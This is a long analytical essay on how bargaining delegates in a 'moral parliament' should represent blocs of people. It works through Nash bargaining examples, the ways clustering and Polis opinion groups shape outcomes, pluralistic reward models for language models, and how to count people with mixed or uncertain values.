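When a lottery is possible, a delegate with a geometric mandate must work out each member's expected gain before multiplying to get the right answer. Suppose that the whole budget must go to one project, but the parties may agree to choose it by lottery. With one delegate per person, the Nash solution gives A, B and C winning chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If a pooled delegate for B and C instead scores each possible result by b^0.75 × c^0.25, every result scores zero, because at least one of them always gets nothing. The delegate is then indifferent between all lotteries.

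A delegate that does this gives a certain win for B and a certain win for C the same score of zero, but prefers a coin toss between them, which scores 0.5. This violates standard expected utility theory, under which a gamble between two equally good prospects is exactly as good as either. John Harsanyi, who described the joint-bargaining paradox, also proved that if the members and the delegate all obey the theory, and the delegate is indifferent whenever all the members are, the delegate's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. In the budget example, a delegate that maximises a weighted sum puts all the bloc's money into one project, unless the weights make a pound for B exactly as good as a pound for C. In that case 30 per cent for B and 10 for C is one of its favourite divisions, but so is 40 for B and nothing for C.

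Chae and Heidhues accept that there may be no utility function that describes how a coalition behaves, and they compare this to the total demand in a market, which need not look like the demand of any single rational buyer. They use Frederik Zeuthen's 1930 account of bargaining, in which each side has a limit on the risk of breakdown it would run by insisting on its own proposal instead of accepting the other's. The side with the lower limit has to concede something, and the talks end when neither side would run any risk. For two ordinary expected-utility maximisers, this leads to the Nash solution.

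The geometric delegate fits this account because it responds to the risk of breakdown just as an ordinary bargainer would. If the chance of agreement halves, every member's expected gain halves, and so does the geometric average of those gains. The delegate treats other gambles differently, with an unusual preference for coin tosses.

### Conditions for the cancellation

The nested bargain matches the per-person one only if members' gains are measured from the same zero points inside the bloc as in the parliament. Suppose that if the talks failed, B and C would still get 10 per cent of the budget each, while A got nothing. Separate delegates would divide the remaining 80 per cent in proportion to their numbers, leaving A with 48 per cent of the budget, B with 34 and C with 18. A pooled delegate for B and C reaches the same division if it subtracts each member's fallback before multiplying.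 If it multiplies the members' full utilities and subtracts the bloc's fallback score afterwards, A gets about 49 per cent, B 38 and C 13, so C's supporters lose over a quarter of their share.

A bloc with its own rule for deadlock can cause a similar distortion. Suppose the bloc has won its 40 per cent of the budget and, if its members can't agree on how to spend it, half goes to B and the rest goes unspent. B's supporters can then count on 20 points before the members start bargaining. They also get three quarters of the other 20, which leaves C with 5 per cent of the budget instead of 10.

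The number of people must also determine the weights, both within groups and between them. For bargaining between coalitions, Chae and Heidhues propose a Nash bargain within each group and another across the groups, but their solution counts every group equally. Applied to A's sixty supporters and the pooled forty, it maximises a × b^0.75 × c^0.25. A gets 50 per cent, B 37.5 and C 12.5. The supporters of B and C still divide their money three to one, so the bargain within their group matches their numbers, and all of the distortion comes from weighting the two groups equally.

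Bergantiños and colleagues identify the assumption responsible. They characterise Chae and Heidhues's solution by five conditions:

- The parties leave no mutual gain unclaimed.
- Changing the zero or the unit of anyone's utility makes no difference.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.
- Members of a coalition who are in symmetrical positions get equal amounts.
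- When everyone is dividing a fixed sum, each coalition gets the same total.

The ordinary Nash solution, which gives each person an equal exponent, meets all of these conditions except the last. A designer who rejects equal totals for groups of different sizes can therefore keep the other four conditions and give each person equal weight.

It matters less whether the bloc debates internally before or after it faces the others. Bergantiños and colleagues compare two procedures. In Vidal-Puga's earlier two-stage model, each coalition first agrees on its own proposal. In the other, a randomly chosen member of a randomly chosen coalition makes a proposal directly to everybody. Both lead to the same payoffs in pure bargaining.

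All of this assumes a single bargain over everything at stake. In Chae and Heidhues's paper on parallel bargaining, two cable television operators in separate towns each negotiate with a local broadcaster. If the operators merge, they can gain bargaining power even though the towns are unconnected. When the merged company negotiates with one broadcaster, it takes its deal with the other as given, which improves its fallback. Its two owners also share the risk of a breakdown, which can make both bolder. A pooled delegate that negotiated each issue separately might likewise win more than its members could alone, at the expense of everyone outside the bloc.

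The members' power to reject a deal matters too. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo model two groups that divide a fixed surplus, where each group must ratify the deal by its own required majority. A group's share does not depend on its size, but a group that requires a larger majority gets more and divides it more equally among its members. In the bloc of forty, B's supporters can ratify a deal alone if the threshold is thirty votes or fewer. At thirty-one they need at least one supporter of C, and since C's supporters all want the same thing, together they can veto the deal. If Sethi and Yoo's result carries over, the stricter threshold would also help the bloc against A, so a rule meant to protect a minority in one bloc would leave the people in another with less.

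### Shared aims and similar aims

People can use the same words for their values and still want different things. Suppose B is a fund for village clinics, and its thirty supporters live in three villages, ten in each. A pound pays for three treatments in the northern village, two in the middle village and one in the southern village.

If all thirty people care equally about patients everywhere, they agree that the money should go north, where it treats the most people. Separate delegates would all argue for this, and so would a pooled delegate with either an averaging or a geometric mandate.

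But each supporter may care only about the clinic in their own village. Thirty separate delegates would then secure 10 per cent of the budget for each clinic. A geometric delegate would do the same, because the cost of a treatment affects only the scale of a member's utility. An averaging delegate would still send the whole 30 per cent north. A pound spent there pays for three treatments that matter to only a third of the members, so average utility rises by one. It rises by two thirds for a pound spent in the middle village and by one third for a pound spent in the southern one. These rises are a third of what they were when everyone cared about all the patients, but their proportions are the same, so the averaging delegate makes the same choice. It does not distinguish thirty people who share one aim from three groups of ten with similar aims of their own, and it therefore spends the southern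 villagers' share on a clinic they don't care about.

The designer can avoid this by building the mandate from what each member wants instead of from a label such as "supports clinics". A sum is still the right mandate for a single impartial value, because a person who cares about every patient equally wants as many treatments as possible. Multiplication is appropriate for combining the preferences of people whose aims compete.

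### Putting members' utilities on one scale

An averaging delegate also needs to know how to compare one member's units of utility with another's. The examples have assumed that every member values having the whole budget spent on their own project at 1. If the designer decided that this was worth twice as much to a supporter of C as to a supporter of B, the delegate would still choose B, because B's supporters outnumber C's by three to one. If it were worth four times as much, the delegate would spend the bloc's whole 40 per cent on C instead. The choice changes at a ratio of three, so a small disagreement about how to measure utility can determine where the bloc's whole share goes.

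Each way of fixing the scale favours some members over others. One common method sets every member's worst possible outcome at 0 and the best at 1. This helps members with mild preferences, because their preferences count as much as other people's strong ones. It weakens members who dread one remote possibility. If a member's scale puts a disaster at 0 and all ordinary outcomes between 0.9 and 1, that member has a tenth of the influence on everyday choices of someone whose ordinary outcomes run from 0 to 1.

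Another method rescales everyone's utilities to have the same standard deviation, a measure of spread, across the possible outcomes. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and one member likes only one of them while another likes five. Each values a liked outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, so their standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5. After rescaling both to 1, the gap between a liked outcome and any other is about 3.3 for the first member and 2 for the second, so this method favours people who like few outcomes. The scale also depends on how the designer lists the outcomes, since adding several versions of one outcome changes the spread.

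The designer might instead rescale each member's values so that the distance from their fallback to their best outcome is 1. This favours people whose fallback is already good. If someone's fallback is worth 0.8 of their best outcome, they have only 0.2 left to gain, and the rescaling multiplies any gain they make by five.

Money is a unit that people already use. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* calls "maximize total utility" a type error if taken literally, because the utilities have no common currency. It recommends using side payments as the currency, maximising economic surplus and splitting it fairly. If both parties can afford to pay for any change in the outcome, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both maximise the surplus and divide it equally. Inside a bloc, this would let B's supporters take the money for their project and compensate C's. However, a scale based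 on willingness to pay favours the rich, because each pound matters less to them and they can offer more pounds for the same benefit. The essay also considers letting parties transfer weight instead of money, which would suit a bloc whose members have unequal wealth but equal weights.

A geometric delegate needs none of these scales, for the same reason that the parliament's Nash formula needs no exchange rate between the parties. But the delegate does need a fallback for each member, which is how well that member would do without an agreement. If the designer overstates the fallback for C's supporters, they get a larger share of the budget.

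## How the blocs are drawn and how many there are

The earlier examples began with people already sorted by the project they support. The designer of a real parliament starts with data about people, such as survey answers, and has to sort them into blocs. The designer must decide what to measure, how to define the distance between two people, which algorithm to use to group those who are close together, and how many groups to look for. The number of groups sets the roster's granularity, which is how finely it separates value systems, and can range from a single bloc containing everybody to one bloc per person.

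### Where the dividing line falls

Suppose 100 people disagree about the economy, where 50 put growth first and 50 put the environment first. They also disagree about culture, where 56 prefer tradition and 44 prefer novelty.

| | Tradition | Novelty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Environment | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The parliament has to divide a culture budget between traditional and new work. Each person's utility is the share that goes to the kind they prefer, and everyone's utility is zero if the talks fail. Each bloc is weighted by its number of members, and its delegate has an averaging mandate.

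If the blocs follow the cultural divide, the delegates have weights of 56 and 44, and novelty gets 44 per cent of the budget. If the blocs follow the economic divide, supporters of tradition outnumber supporters of novelty by 30 to 20 in one bloc and by 26 to 24 in the other. Both delegates then want the whole budget to go to tradition, so novelty gets nothing.

| Blocs | Novelty's share of the budget |
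|---|---|
| One for everybody | 0% |
| Two: growth, environment | 0% |
| Three: growth and tradition, growth and novelty, environment | 38% |
| Two: tradition, novelty | 44% |
| Four: one for each combination | 44% |
| One per person | 44% |

Adding blocs usually brings the result closer to the per-person one, but two blocs divided along the right line come closer than three that ignore it. With a geometric mandate, novelty would get 44 per cent in every row, because the grouping would have no effect.

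A clustering algorithm does not take into account which subject the parliament will discuss. One common method, k-means, treats each person as a point in space and divides people into a fixed number of groups, aiming to minimise the total squared distance between people and the average position of their group. Suppose a survey contains five agree-or-disagree questions on each subject, everybody answers consistently, and the designer scores each answer as +1 or −1. If the designer asks for two groups, the economic divide leaves a total squared distance of about 490 and the cultural divide leaves about 497, so k-means separates growth from environment. A sixth question about culture would raise the economic divide's total to about 588 and leave the cultural divide's unchanged. K-means would then separate tradition from novelty, raising novelty's share from nothing to 44 per cent.

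### From one value system to one per person

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, treat granularity as something to optimise. They define the value system of a society as a combination of three things:

- a shared "grounding", which fixes what each value means by ranking the options according to how well they serve it;
- a list of value systems, each of which gives every value a weight;
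- an assignment of each person to one value system on the list.

The list can contain anywhere from one value system to one per person, so a single bloc and a delegate for each person are both special cases.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues judge a list by two measures. Representativeness is the proportion of a person's stated choices that their assigned value system reproduces, averaged over everyone. Conciseness is the proportion of choices on which two value systems disagree, calculated for the most similar pair on the list. To balance the two, they adapt the Dunn index, a standard measure of how well a set of groups fits the data:

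index = conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

The index is high if the value systems reproduce the choices of the people assigned to them with few errors and differ clearly from one another. A list with one value system per person could reproduce everybody's choices, but its conciseness would be zero if any two people had the same preferences.

That penalty makes sense for a researcher who wants a short description of a society. It has less to do with fairness in a parliament, because duplicate blocs gain no power in a Nash bargain if weights follow head counts. A designer may still want a short roster because it is easier to run or understand.

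Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues find the groups with a version of expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between assigning each person to the value system that best reproduces their choices and adjusting each value system to fit the people assigned to it. Because this can settle on a poor grouping, they keep several candidate groupings in memory and occasionally add a group, remove one or alter the weights at random.

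### A test on 388 rail travellers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on a Swiss survey in which 388 rail travellers each chose nine times between two routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that people weighed three values: saving time, saving money and comfort. They defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. If a route was better on only one of these, they left the comfort ranking to the algorithm.

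With a single group, representativeness was 0.807, so one value system reproduced a little over seven of the average traveller's nine choices. That value system gave almost all the weight to comfort, possibly because the algorithm had some freedom to define comfort. Representativeness was about 0.815 with two groups and 0.845 with three, so three groups reproduced about a third of a choice more per person than one group did.

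The index was highest with two groups, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose three because two represented people hardly any better than one. The algorithm could not determine the number of groups by itself. They allowed it up to twelve, and it always used as many as it could, because each person joins the group that fits them best and a good fit is easier to find among more groups.

| Average size of group | Main weights | Purpose of travel |
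|---|---|---|
| 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 6% on business, against 9% of all travellers |
| 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 23% on business |
| 38 | Cost 0.89 | 16% shopping, against 8% of all travellers |

If these groups became blocs weighted in proportion to their size, the delegate for comfort would have 68 per cent of the weight, the delegate for time 23 per cent and the delegate for cost 10 per cent.

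The algorithm had no information about why people were travelling, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues regard the link with business and shopping as a sign that the groups reflect something real. But the groups may reflect something other than values. The same person might belong to the second group when travelling for work on Monday and the third when going shopping on Saturday. The third group also had a household income about 9 per cent below average and less access to a car. Choosing a cheap train because money is short does not show that someone considers thrift more important than comfort.

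A travel survey can show that an algorithm is able to find a few distinct patterns in a small number of choices per person, but it provides little evidence about whether moral outlooks also form groups. The travellers chose what would happen to themselves, whereas moral disagreements are often about what should happen to others. In each question, the travellers also had to trade off things that most people are willing to trade, but some people would refuse to trade away a moral principle for anything.

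The shared grounding is another difficulty, because people who all value justice may disagree about which policy is just, even though everybody agrees on which train is faster. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that a shared grounding may not exist in a multicultural society. Without one, an algorithm could put people in the same bloc because they give the same weight to the same word, even if they mean different things by it, as with the supporters of village clinics who each cared about a different village.

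The groups depended on the model. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues enforced the definitions of the three values less strictly, the groups changed to 166, 149 and 73 people and representativeness rose to 0.864. The group that cared almost exclusively about cost grew from 38 people to 73, so its share of the weight in a parliament would have risen from 10 to 19 per cent, even though no traveller had changed an answer.

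In the second experiment, the researchers fitted one flexible model to everyone's choices without naming any values, and it reproduced 96.4 per cent of the choices. Some of the apparent disagreement between travellers may therefore have come from forcing their choices into weighted sums of three simple values. The flexible model may also have memorised some of the answers, since each traveller compared different trips.

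*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to sequences of decisions and learns a separate course of action for each group. The tests used simulated societies, so the results are evidence about the algorithm, not about how real people's values cluster.

### Grouping people to train language models

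The two-step algorithm came from earlier work on language models. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model's minimum error for a group increases as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population falls. In one experiment, the majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. A language model trained with a single reward model wrote very positive text but did not make it concise.

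Chakraborty and colleagues instead used expectation-maximisation to divide people into groups, with a reward model for each, and then trained the language model to maximise the worst-off group's score. A group's size has no effect on this objective, and neither does duplicating a group, since a copy cannot lower the minimum. The result still depends on how people are divided. Under the same rule, a parliament of averaging delegates would give novelty half of the culture budget if the blocs followed the cultural divide and nothing if they followed the economic one.

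Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues avoid fixed groups in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). They point out that people's preferences vary with context, and that people who share every recorded characteristic can still disagree sharply. Very small groups may also provide too little data to train a reward model.

Halpern and colleagues instead propose a collection of weighted reward models that reproduces the proportions in which people disagree. If 70 per cent of people prefer one answer to another, models holding 70 per cent of the total weight should score it higher. They call this pairwise calibration, and measure the error as the average squared gap between the two proportions. They prove that the number of models needed to keep the error below ε is at most proportional to 1/ε, however many people there are, so a collection ten times as large is enough to guarantee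 an error ten times smaller. They also show that the most extreme models can be removed with little loss of accuracy. Finding a perfectly calibrated collection can be computationally intractable, so they build an approximate one step by step, training each new model on the errors that remain.

The method does not require data on who gave which answer, but without that data it cannot identify the real groups. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many combinations of individual preferences can produce the same proportions. In the growth and tradition example, the survey totals were 50 to 50 on the economy and 56 to 44 on culture. The same totals would arise if 50 people favoured growth and tradition, 6 favoured the environment and tradition, and 44 favoured the environment and novelty. With one bloc for growth and one for the environment, novelty got nothing in the original population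 but would get about 42 per cent in this second one, because most of the environment bloc now prefers novelty.

If a designer used a calibrated collection of reward models as the delegates, people couldn't tell which delegate represented them. Calibration also ensures only that the right proportion of delegates prefer one option to another. It doesn't ensure that the strength of those preferences is accurate, and delegates would need to know that strength to bargain.

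Other methods learn a reward function for each person, which the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes as a finer level of granularity. Most people supply too few comparisons to train a whole model from their data alone, so these methods assume that everyone's preferences combine the same few components. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a small set of shared reward functions and, for each person, a set of weights that add up to 1. The weighted sum is that person's reward model, and the method forms a jury from these models.

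A designer could use the same technique to give each person a delegate without collecting thousands of answers from everyone. The number of shared reward functions would still limit how much the delegates could differ. If none of those functions captured what a person cared about, no choice of weights could make the delegate represent that person accurately.

Halpern and colleagues also prefer a small number of reward models on principle, because they worry that tailoring an AI to each individual would create echo chambers. This worry applies less to a moral parliament, because its delegates have to agree on one outcome for everybody.

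### Opinion groups in Polis

Polis is an open-source platform for public consultations, and its users include the governments of Taiwan and several other countries. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) discuss it in *Bridging Systems* as an example of software that can help people find common ground across social divides.

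Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the software finds opinion groups. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It fills each missing vote with the average of the other participants' votes on that statement. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements, because they would cluster near the middle.

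The software then uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which people's votes vary most, to place everyone on a two-dimensional map. It runs k-means on this map for two, three, four and five groups. It chooses between these numbers using the silhouette coefficient, which is high when people are close to the rest of their own group and far from other groups. While voting continues, the software switches to a new number of groups only after that number scores best four times in a row.

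The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, acknowledges in *Opinion Groups* that there is no single right way to detect groups and that k-means can find only a limited range of patterns. Its page *Opinion Group* says that groups could also be defined by people's responses to a few hand-picked statements. The person who picked the statements would then be choosing the dividing line directly.

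Polis uses the groups to find statements with broad support. For each statement, it estimates the probability that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplies these probabilities together:

group-informed consensus = ∏ P(agree in group g)

Polis adds 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes before dividing, to avoid extreme estimates from a handful of votes. Without this small correction, the scores for two statements in a population with groups of 90 and 10 people are as follows.

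| | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the group of 90 | 95% | 70% |
| Support in the group of 10 | 20% | 70% |
| Score with two groups | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Score with everyone in one group | 0.875 | 0.70 |

With two groups, the second statement has the higher score. If Polis treated everyone as one group, the first would score higher, because 87.5% of people agree with it and 70% agree with the second.

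The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the score as a defence against the tyranny of the majority, since even a small group can block a statement if it unites against it. The formula resembles a Nash product in which every group has equal weight, so a group of ten has the same power as a group of ninety. If each group's exponent were instead its share of the population, the scores would be about 0.81 and 0.70, and the first statement would win again. In this example, multiplying the groups' support therefore protects the smaller group only if its members also get more weight per person. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can change significantly with the choice of groups.

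The number of groups affects a statement's score even when every group supports it equally. A statement with 70 per cent support in every group scores 0.49 with two groups but 0.17 with five. A fixed pass mark is therefore harder to reach when the software finds more groups.

### A constitution for a chatbot

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used this score to choose principles for a language model. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275.

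Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups. The published diagram gives their sizes as 708 and 386, which total more than the 1,002 people in the sample. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-informed consensus and accepted them from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This set the cutoff at 0.723. They then combined similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, which produced a constitution of 75 principles (Anthropic, 2023).

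A statement that is equally popular in every group needs about 85 per cent support to reach 0.723 with two groups, about 90 per cent with three and about 94 per cent with five. The researchers would presumably have adjusted the pass mark to get the same number of ideas, but a different grouping could also have changed how the statements ranked. For example, a statement with 86 per cent support in both of two groups scores 0.74 and passes. One with 95 per cent in the larger group and 70 per cent in the smaller scores 0.67 and fails, even though about 86 per cent of all participants support it too.

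The grouping probably mattered less here than it would in a more divided population. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation on a scale from 0, when everybody votes the same way, to 1, when agreement and disagreement are equal. The median statement scored 0.25. When large majorities of both groups approve of a statement, moving some people between the groups makes little difference. It makes more difference for contested statements near the pass mark.

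Huang and colleagues trained a model on the public constitution and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's own. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the first showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. This shows that developers can train a working model on principles chosen this way, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of using two groups.

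The constitution also differs from a set of mandates in that each principle entered it separately, and Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Polis records that somebody supports both free speech and protection from harmful content, for example, but not how much of one they would give up for the other. A designer who used Polis to draw the blocs would have to ask people about such trade-offs before the delegates could bargain.

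### Choosing the number of groups

In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations, each with at least a hundred participants. Of the 114 with a recorded number of groups, 75 per cent had two. The procedure for choosing the number of groups considers only two to five, so it cannot return a single group. A report of two opinion groups is therefore weak evidence that the public is divided in two.

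The number of groups can also depend on the order of events during a conversation. Polis updates its map as votes arrive and starts each calculation from the previous result, which saves time but lets earlier votes influence the final grouping. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups for 112 conversations directly from the final votes and got a different answer in 42 of them, higher in 33 and lower in 9. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more accurate, and recommends that organisers run their own analysis after voting ends. The original groupings cannot be reproduced from the published data, which omit the intermediate calculations.

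This would be a serious weakness in a parliament, where people might reasonably ask why they were put in one bloc and not another. Missing votes add to the uncertainty. In conversations that accepted many new statements, the typical participant voted on only 15 per cent of them, so most entries in the table were averages rather than votes. The organisers also write many of the first statements, with a median of 23 per conversation, and their choice of subjects can move the dividing line in the same way as the extra question about culture.

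*Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data* (2021) compared three algorithms for grouping people by opinion, using simulated data and two real surveys, and found that they identified consistent groups. This makes it less likely that the groups were an accident of one method. But all three algorithms used the same survey answers, so their agreement cannot show that the questions covered the right subjects in the right proportions.

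In other cases, the result varies with the algorithm, as *Mathematical measures of societal polarisation* (2022) warns. The paper also explains that the number of groups can be misleading on its own, because a population with many groups may look deeply divided even though 85 per cent of people belong to one of them. If the other 15 per cent formed five groups and every bloc had equal bargaining weight, the largest bloc would have only a sixth of the total.

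## People whose values are mixed

Some people have a mixed profile, meaning that they partly share the value systems of two or more blocs. Suppose that a hundred people must divide a budget between projects A and B, and that a survey scores each of them from 0, for complete support of B, to 1, for complete support of A. Sixty people score 1, twenty score 0 and the other twenty score 0.5. The designer must decide how to count those last twenty, but cannot do so from their scores alone.

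### Three people with the same score

Una, Sam and Bea all score 0.5. Una thinks one of the two value systems is right and gives each a probability of 50 per cent. Sam holds both and adds them up, so a pound for A is worth as much to Sam as a pound for B. Bea wants a balance and dislikes either extreme.

If a and b are the two projects' shares of the budget, Sam's utility is (a + b)/2, which is 0.5 however the whole budget is split. Bea's utility is √(ab), which is 0.5 for an even split, about 0.43 if A gets three quarters, and zero if either project gets everything.

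We could tell them apart by asking a few more questions. Given a choice between an even split and the whole budget for A, Bea takes the even split and Sam has no preference. Una would like to hear another argument before choosing. Sam and Bea have no reason to wait, because neither is in doubt.

A survey that asks only for a choice between all A and all B would miss this. If the twenty people with mixed profiles divide ten to ten, the survey can't show whether they are twenty people like Sam who pick at random or ten firm supporters of each project. *MoPLEx* (2026), which studies how to train language models on the preferences of several groups at once, describes a general version of this problem, in which short rankings do not contain enough information to identify the mixture of preferences that produced them. Asking people to rank the even split as well would reveal those like Bea, who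 would put it first.

Political scientists face a similar problem with moderates. Using American surveys with 285,485 respondents, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Moderates* that 72.8 per cent gave answers that fit a single scale from liberal to conservative, about one in five had real opinions that did not fit it, and 6.5 per cent were inattentive, answering as if at random. The first type includes genuine centrists, who might oppose both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to 15 dollars, but a conventional score can also put people of the other two types in the middle. Fowler and colleagues needed at least twenty policy questions per person for reliable estimates.

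Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also called *Moderates*, argue that this method overestimates how many people fit the scale. It assumes that people fit unless they answer randomly or belong to a single cluster with distinctive views, and simulations showed that the resulting error is large. Many apparent centrists may therefore hold strong views that point in different directions. A recent poll also suggests that people who call themselves moderates differ widely in what they want. Strength In Numbers (2026) reports that Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal party and used a language model to group the answers. Most self-described moderates wanted a party of the left or the right, one focused on the cost of living, or one opposed to the political system, while few wanted a centrist party.

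### Four ways to represent twenty mixed people

The designer could assign the twenty people to the nearer bloc, but they are exactly halfway between the two, so a tie-breaking rule must decide. If they all join A, the weights are 80 and 20, so A gets 80 per cent of the budget. If they all join B, A gets 60 per cent. A tiny change in their answers could move a fifth of the money.

Splitting each of the twenty people's weight equally between the blocs avoids this jump. A's delegate then has a weight of 70 and B's has 30, so A gets 70 per cent. If all twenty leaned towards A by 51 to 49 and their weight were split in that ratio, A's share would rise only to 70.2 per cent.

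The designer could also give each of the twenty a delegate of their own. If they are all like Sam, each delegate contributes the same factor of 0.5 for every division of the budget. These factors cannot affect which division has the largest product, so the sixty supporters of A and the twenty supporters of B settle the matter and A gets 75 per cent. If the twenty are all like Bea, the product is

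a⁶⁰ × b²⁰ × (√(ab))²⁰ = a⁷⁰ × b³⁰

and A gets 70 per cent, exactly as it did when the designer divided their weight.

The fourth option is to create a new bloc for people who hold the same mixture of values. If all its members have the same values and the bloc has a weight of 20, clone independence guarantees the same result as twenty separate delegates with those values.

| Treatment of the twenty mixed people | A's share if they are like Sam | A's share if they are like Bea |
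|---|---|---|
| All assigned to A | 80% | 80% |
| All assigned to B | 60% | 60% |
| Weight divided equally | 70% | 70% |
| A delegate each | 75% | 70% |
| A new bloc with a weight of 20 | 75% | 70% |

A person who gives a fraction s of one unit of weight to A and the rest to B contributes a^s × b^(1−s) to the product. When s is one half, this is √(ab), which is Bea's utility. Dividing weight therefore represents Bea exactly, but it assigns Sam the same utility as Bea. Sam loses nothing, because Sam is equally happy with 70 and 75 per cent. The supporters of A, however, lose five percentage points to the supporters of B because the designer wrongly assumed that Sam wants balance.

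The exact match depends on how much Bea dislikes imbalance. If her utility were instead the smaller of the two shares, it would equal b whenever A had more than half the budget. Twenty people like her would then bargain just like twenty supporters of B, and A would get 60 per cent. Dividing their weight would give them less balance than they want. The match also fails if the whole budget must go to one project and the parties can only agree on a lottery. Bea values every possible result at zero, as the geometric delegate did in the earlier lottery, but the delegates who split her weight would each value a chance of winning.

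A new bloc works less well when its members lean in different directions. Suppose ten of the twenty add up their values but care four times as much about A as about B, while the other ten do the reverse. If each has a delegate, they reduce A's share from 75 to about 73 per cent, because the division already favours A and the ten who lean towards B have more to gain from changing it. A single delegate that averages their utilities would be indifferent between all divisions, so A's share would stay at 75 per cent.

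The choice of treatment often matters less when a good compromise exists. In the earlier example, where the compromise was worth 0.7 to each side, the parliament chose it whenever the first side had between 30 and 70 per cent of the weight. Suppose that 55 people support the first side, 25 support the second and 20 have mixed profiles. Assigning all 20 to the first side gives that side 75 per cent of the weight and a one-in-six chance of getting its favourite option. Under every other treatment, the parliament chooses the compromise. Sam's own delegate also supports it, because Sam values the compromise at 0.7 and either side's favourite at 0.5.

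### When a person is unsure

Una's delegate is harder to design, because philosophers disagree about what someone in her position should do. One popular answer is to maximise expected moral value, weighting each theory by her credence in it. If Una can measure both value systems on the same scale, this makes her delegate identical to Sam's, and twenty people like her leave A with 75 per cent.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, prefers to let the theories bargain, each with resources in proportion to credence. For two unrelated causes, this means splitting the money between them. If Una's credences are equal, her delegate should then want the same as Bea's, and A gets 70 per cent. Assigning Una to the nearest bloc corresponds to following one's favourite theory, a rule Plant rejects.

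The choice matters more if the stakes are much higher on one theory than on the others. In one of Plant's examples, a person has 60 per cent credence in total utilitarianism and 40 per cent in a view that gives priority to helping people in poverty. On total utilitarianism, reducing the risk of human extinction does hundreds of times more good per pound than reducing poverty. If the person maximised expected moral value, they would give all the money to reducing extinction risk, even with only 1 per cent credence in utilitarianism. In the budget example, Una might think that a pound for A would be worth a hundred times as much if A's value system were right as a pound for B would be if B's were right. Her delegate would then bargain almost exactly like a supporter of A, and twenty people like her would raise A's share to about 80 per cent.

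Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop the bargaining approach further. They start from the intuition that someone torn between funding deworming pills abroad and soup kitchens at home should split the donation in proportion to credence, and note that some philanthropists apparently distribute very large sums this way. They do not consider this conclusive and acknowledge that the intuition is far from universal.

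A designer who uses extrapolated volition as the mandate might avoid the question. With better information and more reflection, Una might make up her mind. If twenty people like her would each decide independently, about ten would end up on each side and A would get about 70 per cent. If a single argument would convince them all, A's share should be either 80 or 60 per cent, depending on the argument. Dividing their weight would still give A 70 per cent, which would be wrong in either case.

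### A parliament inside one person

Someone who has no doubts today may still lack a single set of values for a delegate to represent. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel raised the "too many voices" objection to theories that define a person's good as whatever a fully informed version of that person would advise. People's outlooks change over their lives, so each person has many possible informed versions, and these may give conflicting advice. Choosing one seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to weigh their preferences against each other.

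*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) proposes using a parliament to find one person's extrapolated volition. A computer simulates several versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths of development. Some of them join a parliament, where they vote and trade with one another. In a comment on the piece, Yudkowsky called Bostrom's parliament the best model so far for this problem, and thought that only the available hardware limited the number of voices.

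Another commenter asked why a parliament should settle comparisons within a person when people don't accept it as a final answer to comparisons between persons. Muehlhauser and Williamson recognise that the two problems are basically the same. They argue that the inner parliament only has to estimate what someone values well enough to guide the design of an AI, not define it. That is a reasonable standard, but the estimate still depends on which versions of the person get seats. They warn that if most of a person's possible lives would drive that person insane, choosing versions at random could produce "a vote by the mad". In a less extreme case, if someone favoured B until the age of forty and has favoured A ever since, that person's mandate would depend on how many younger versions the designer included.

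Dividing a person into more parts can also change the result even when their total weight stays the same. *Respecting your local preferences* describes someone who is two thirds committed to saving the world and one third to playing video games, and who might live in any of five worlds. The same effort does one unit of good in the first world, two in the second, and so on up to five in the fifth. If one delegate represents video games in all five worlds, the Nash solution has the person play all the time in the first two and never in the others.

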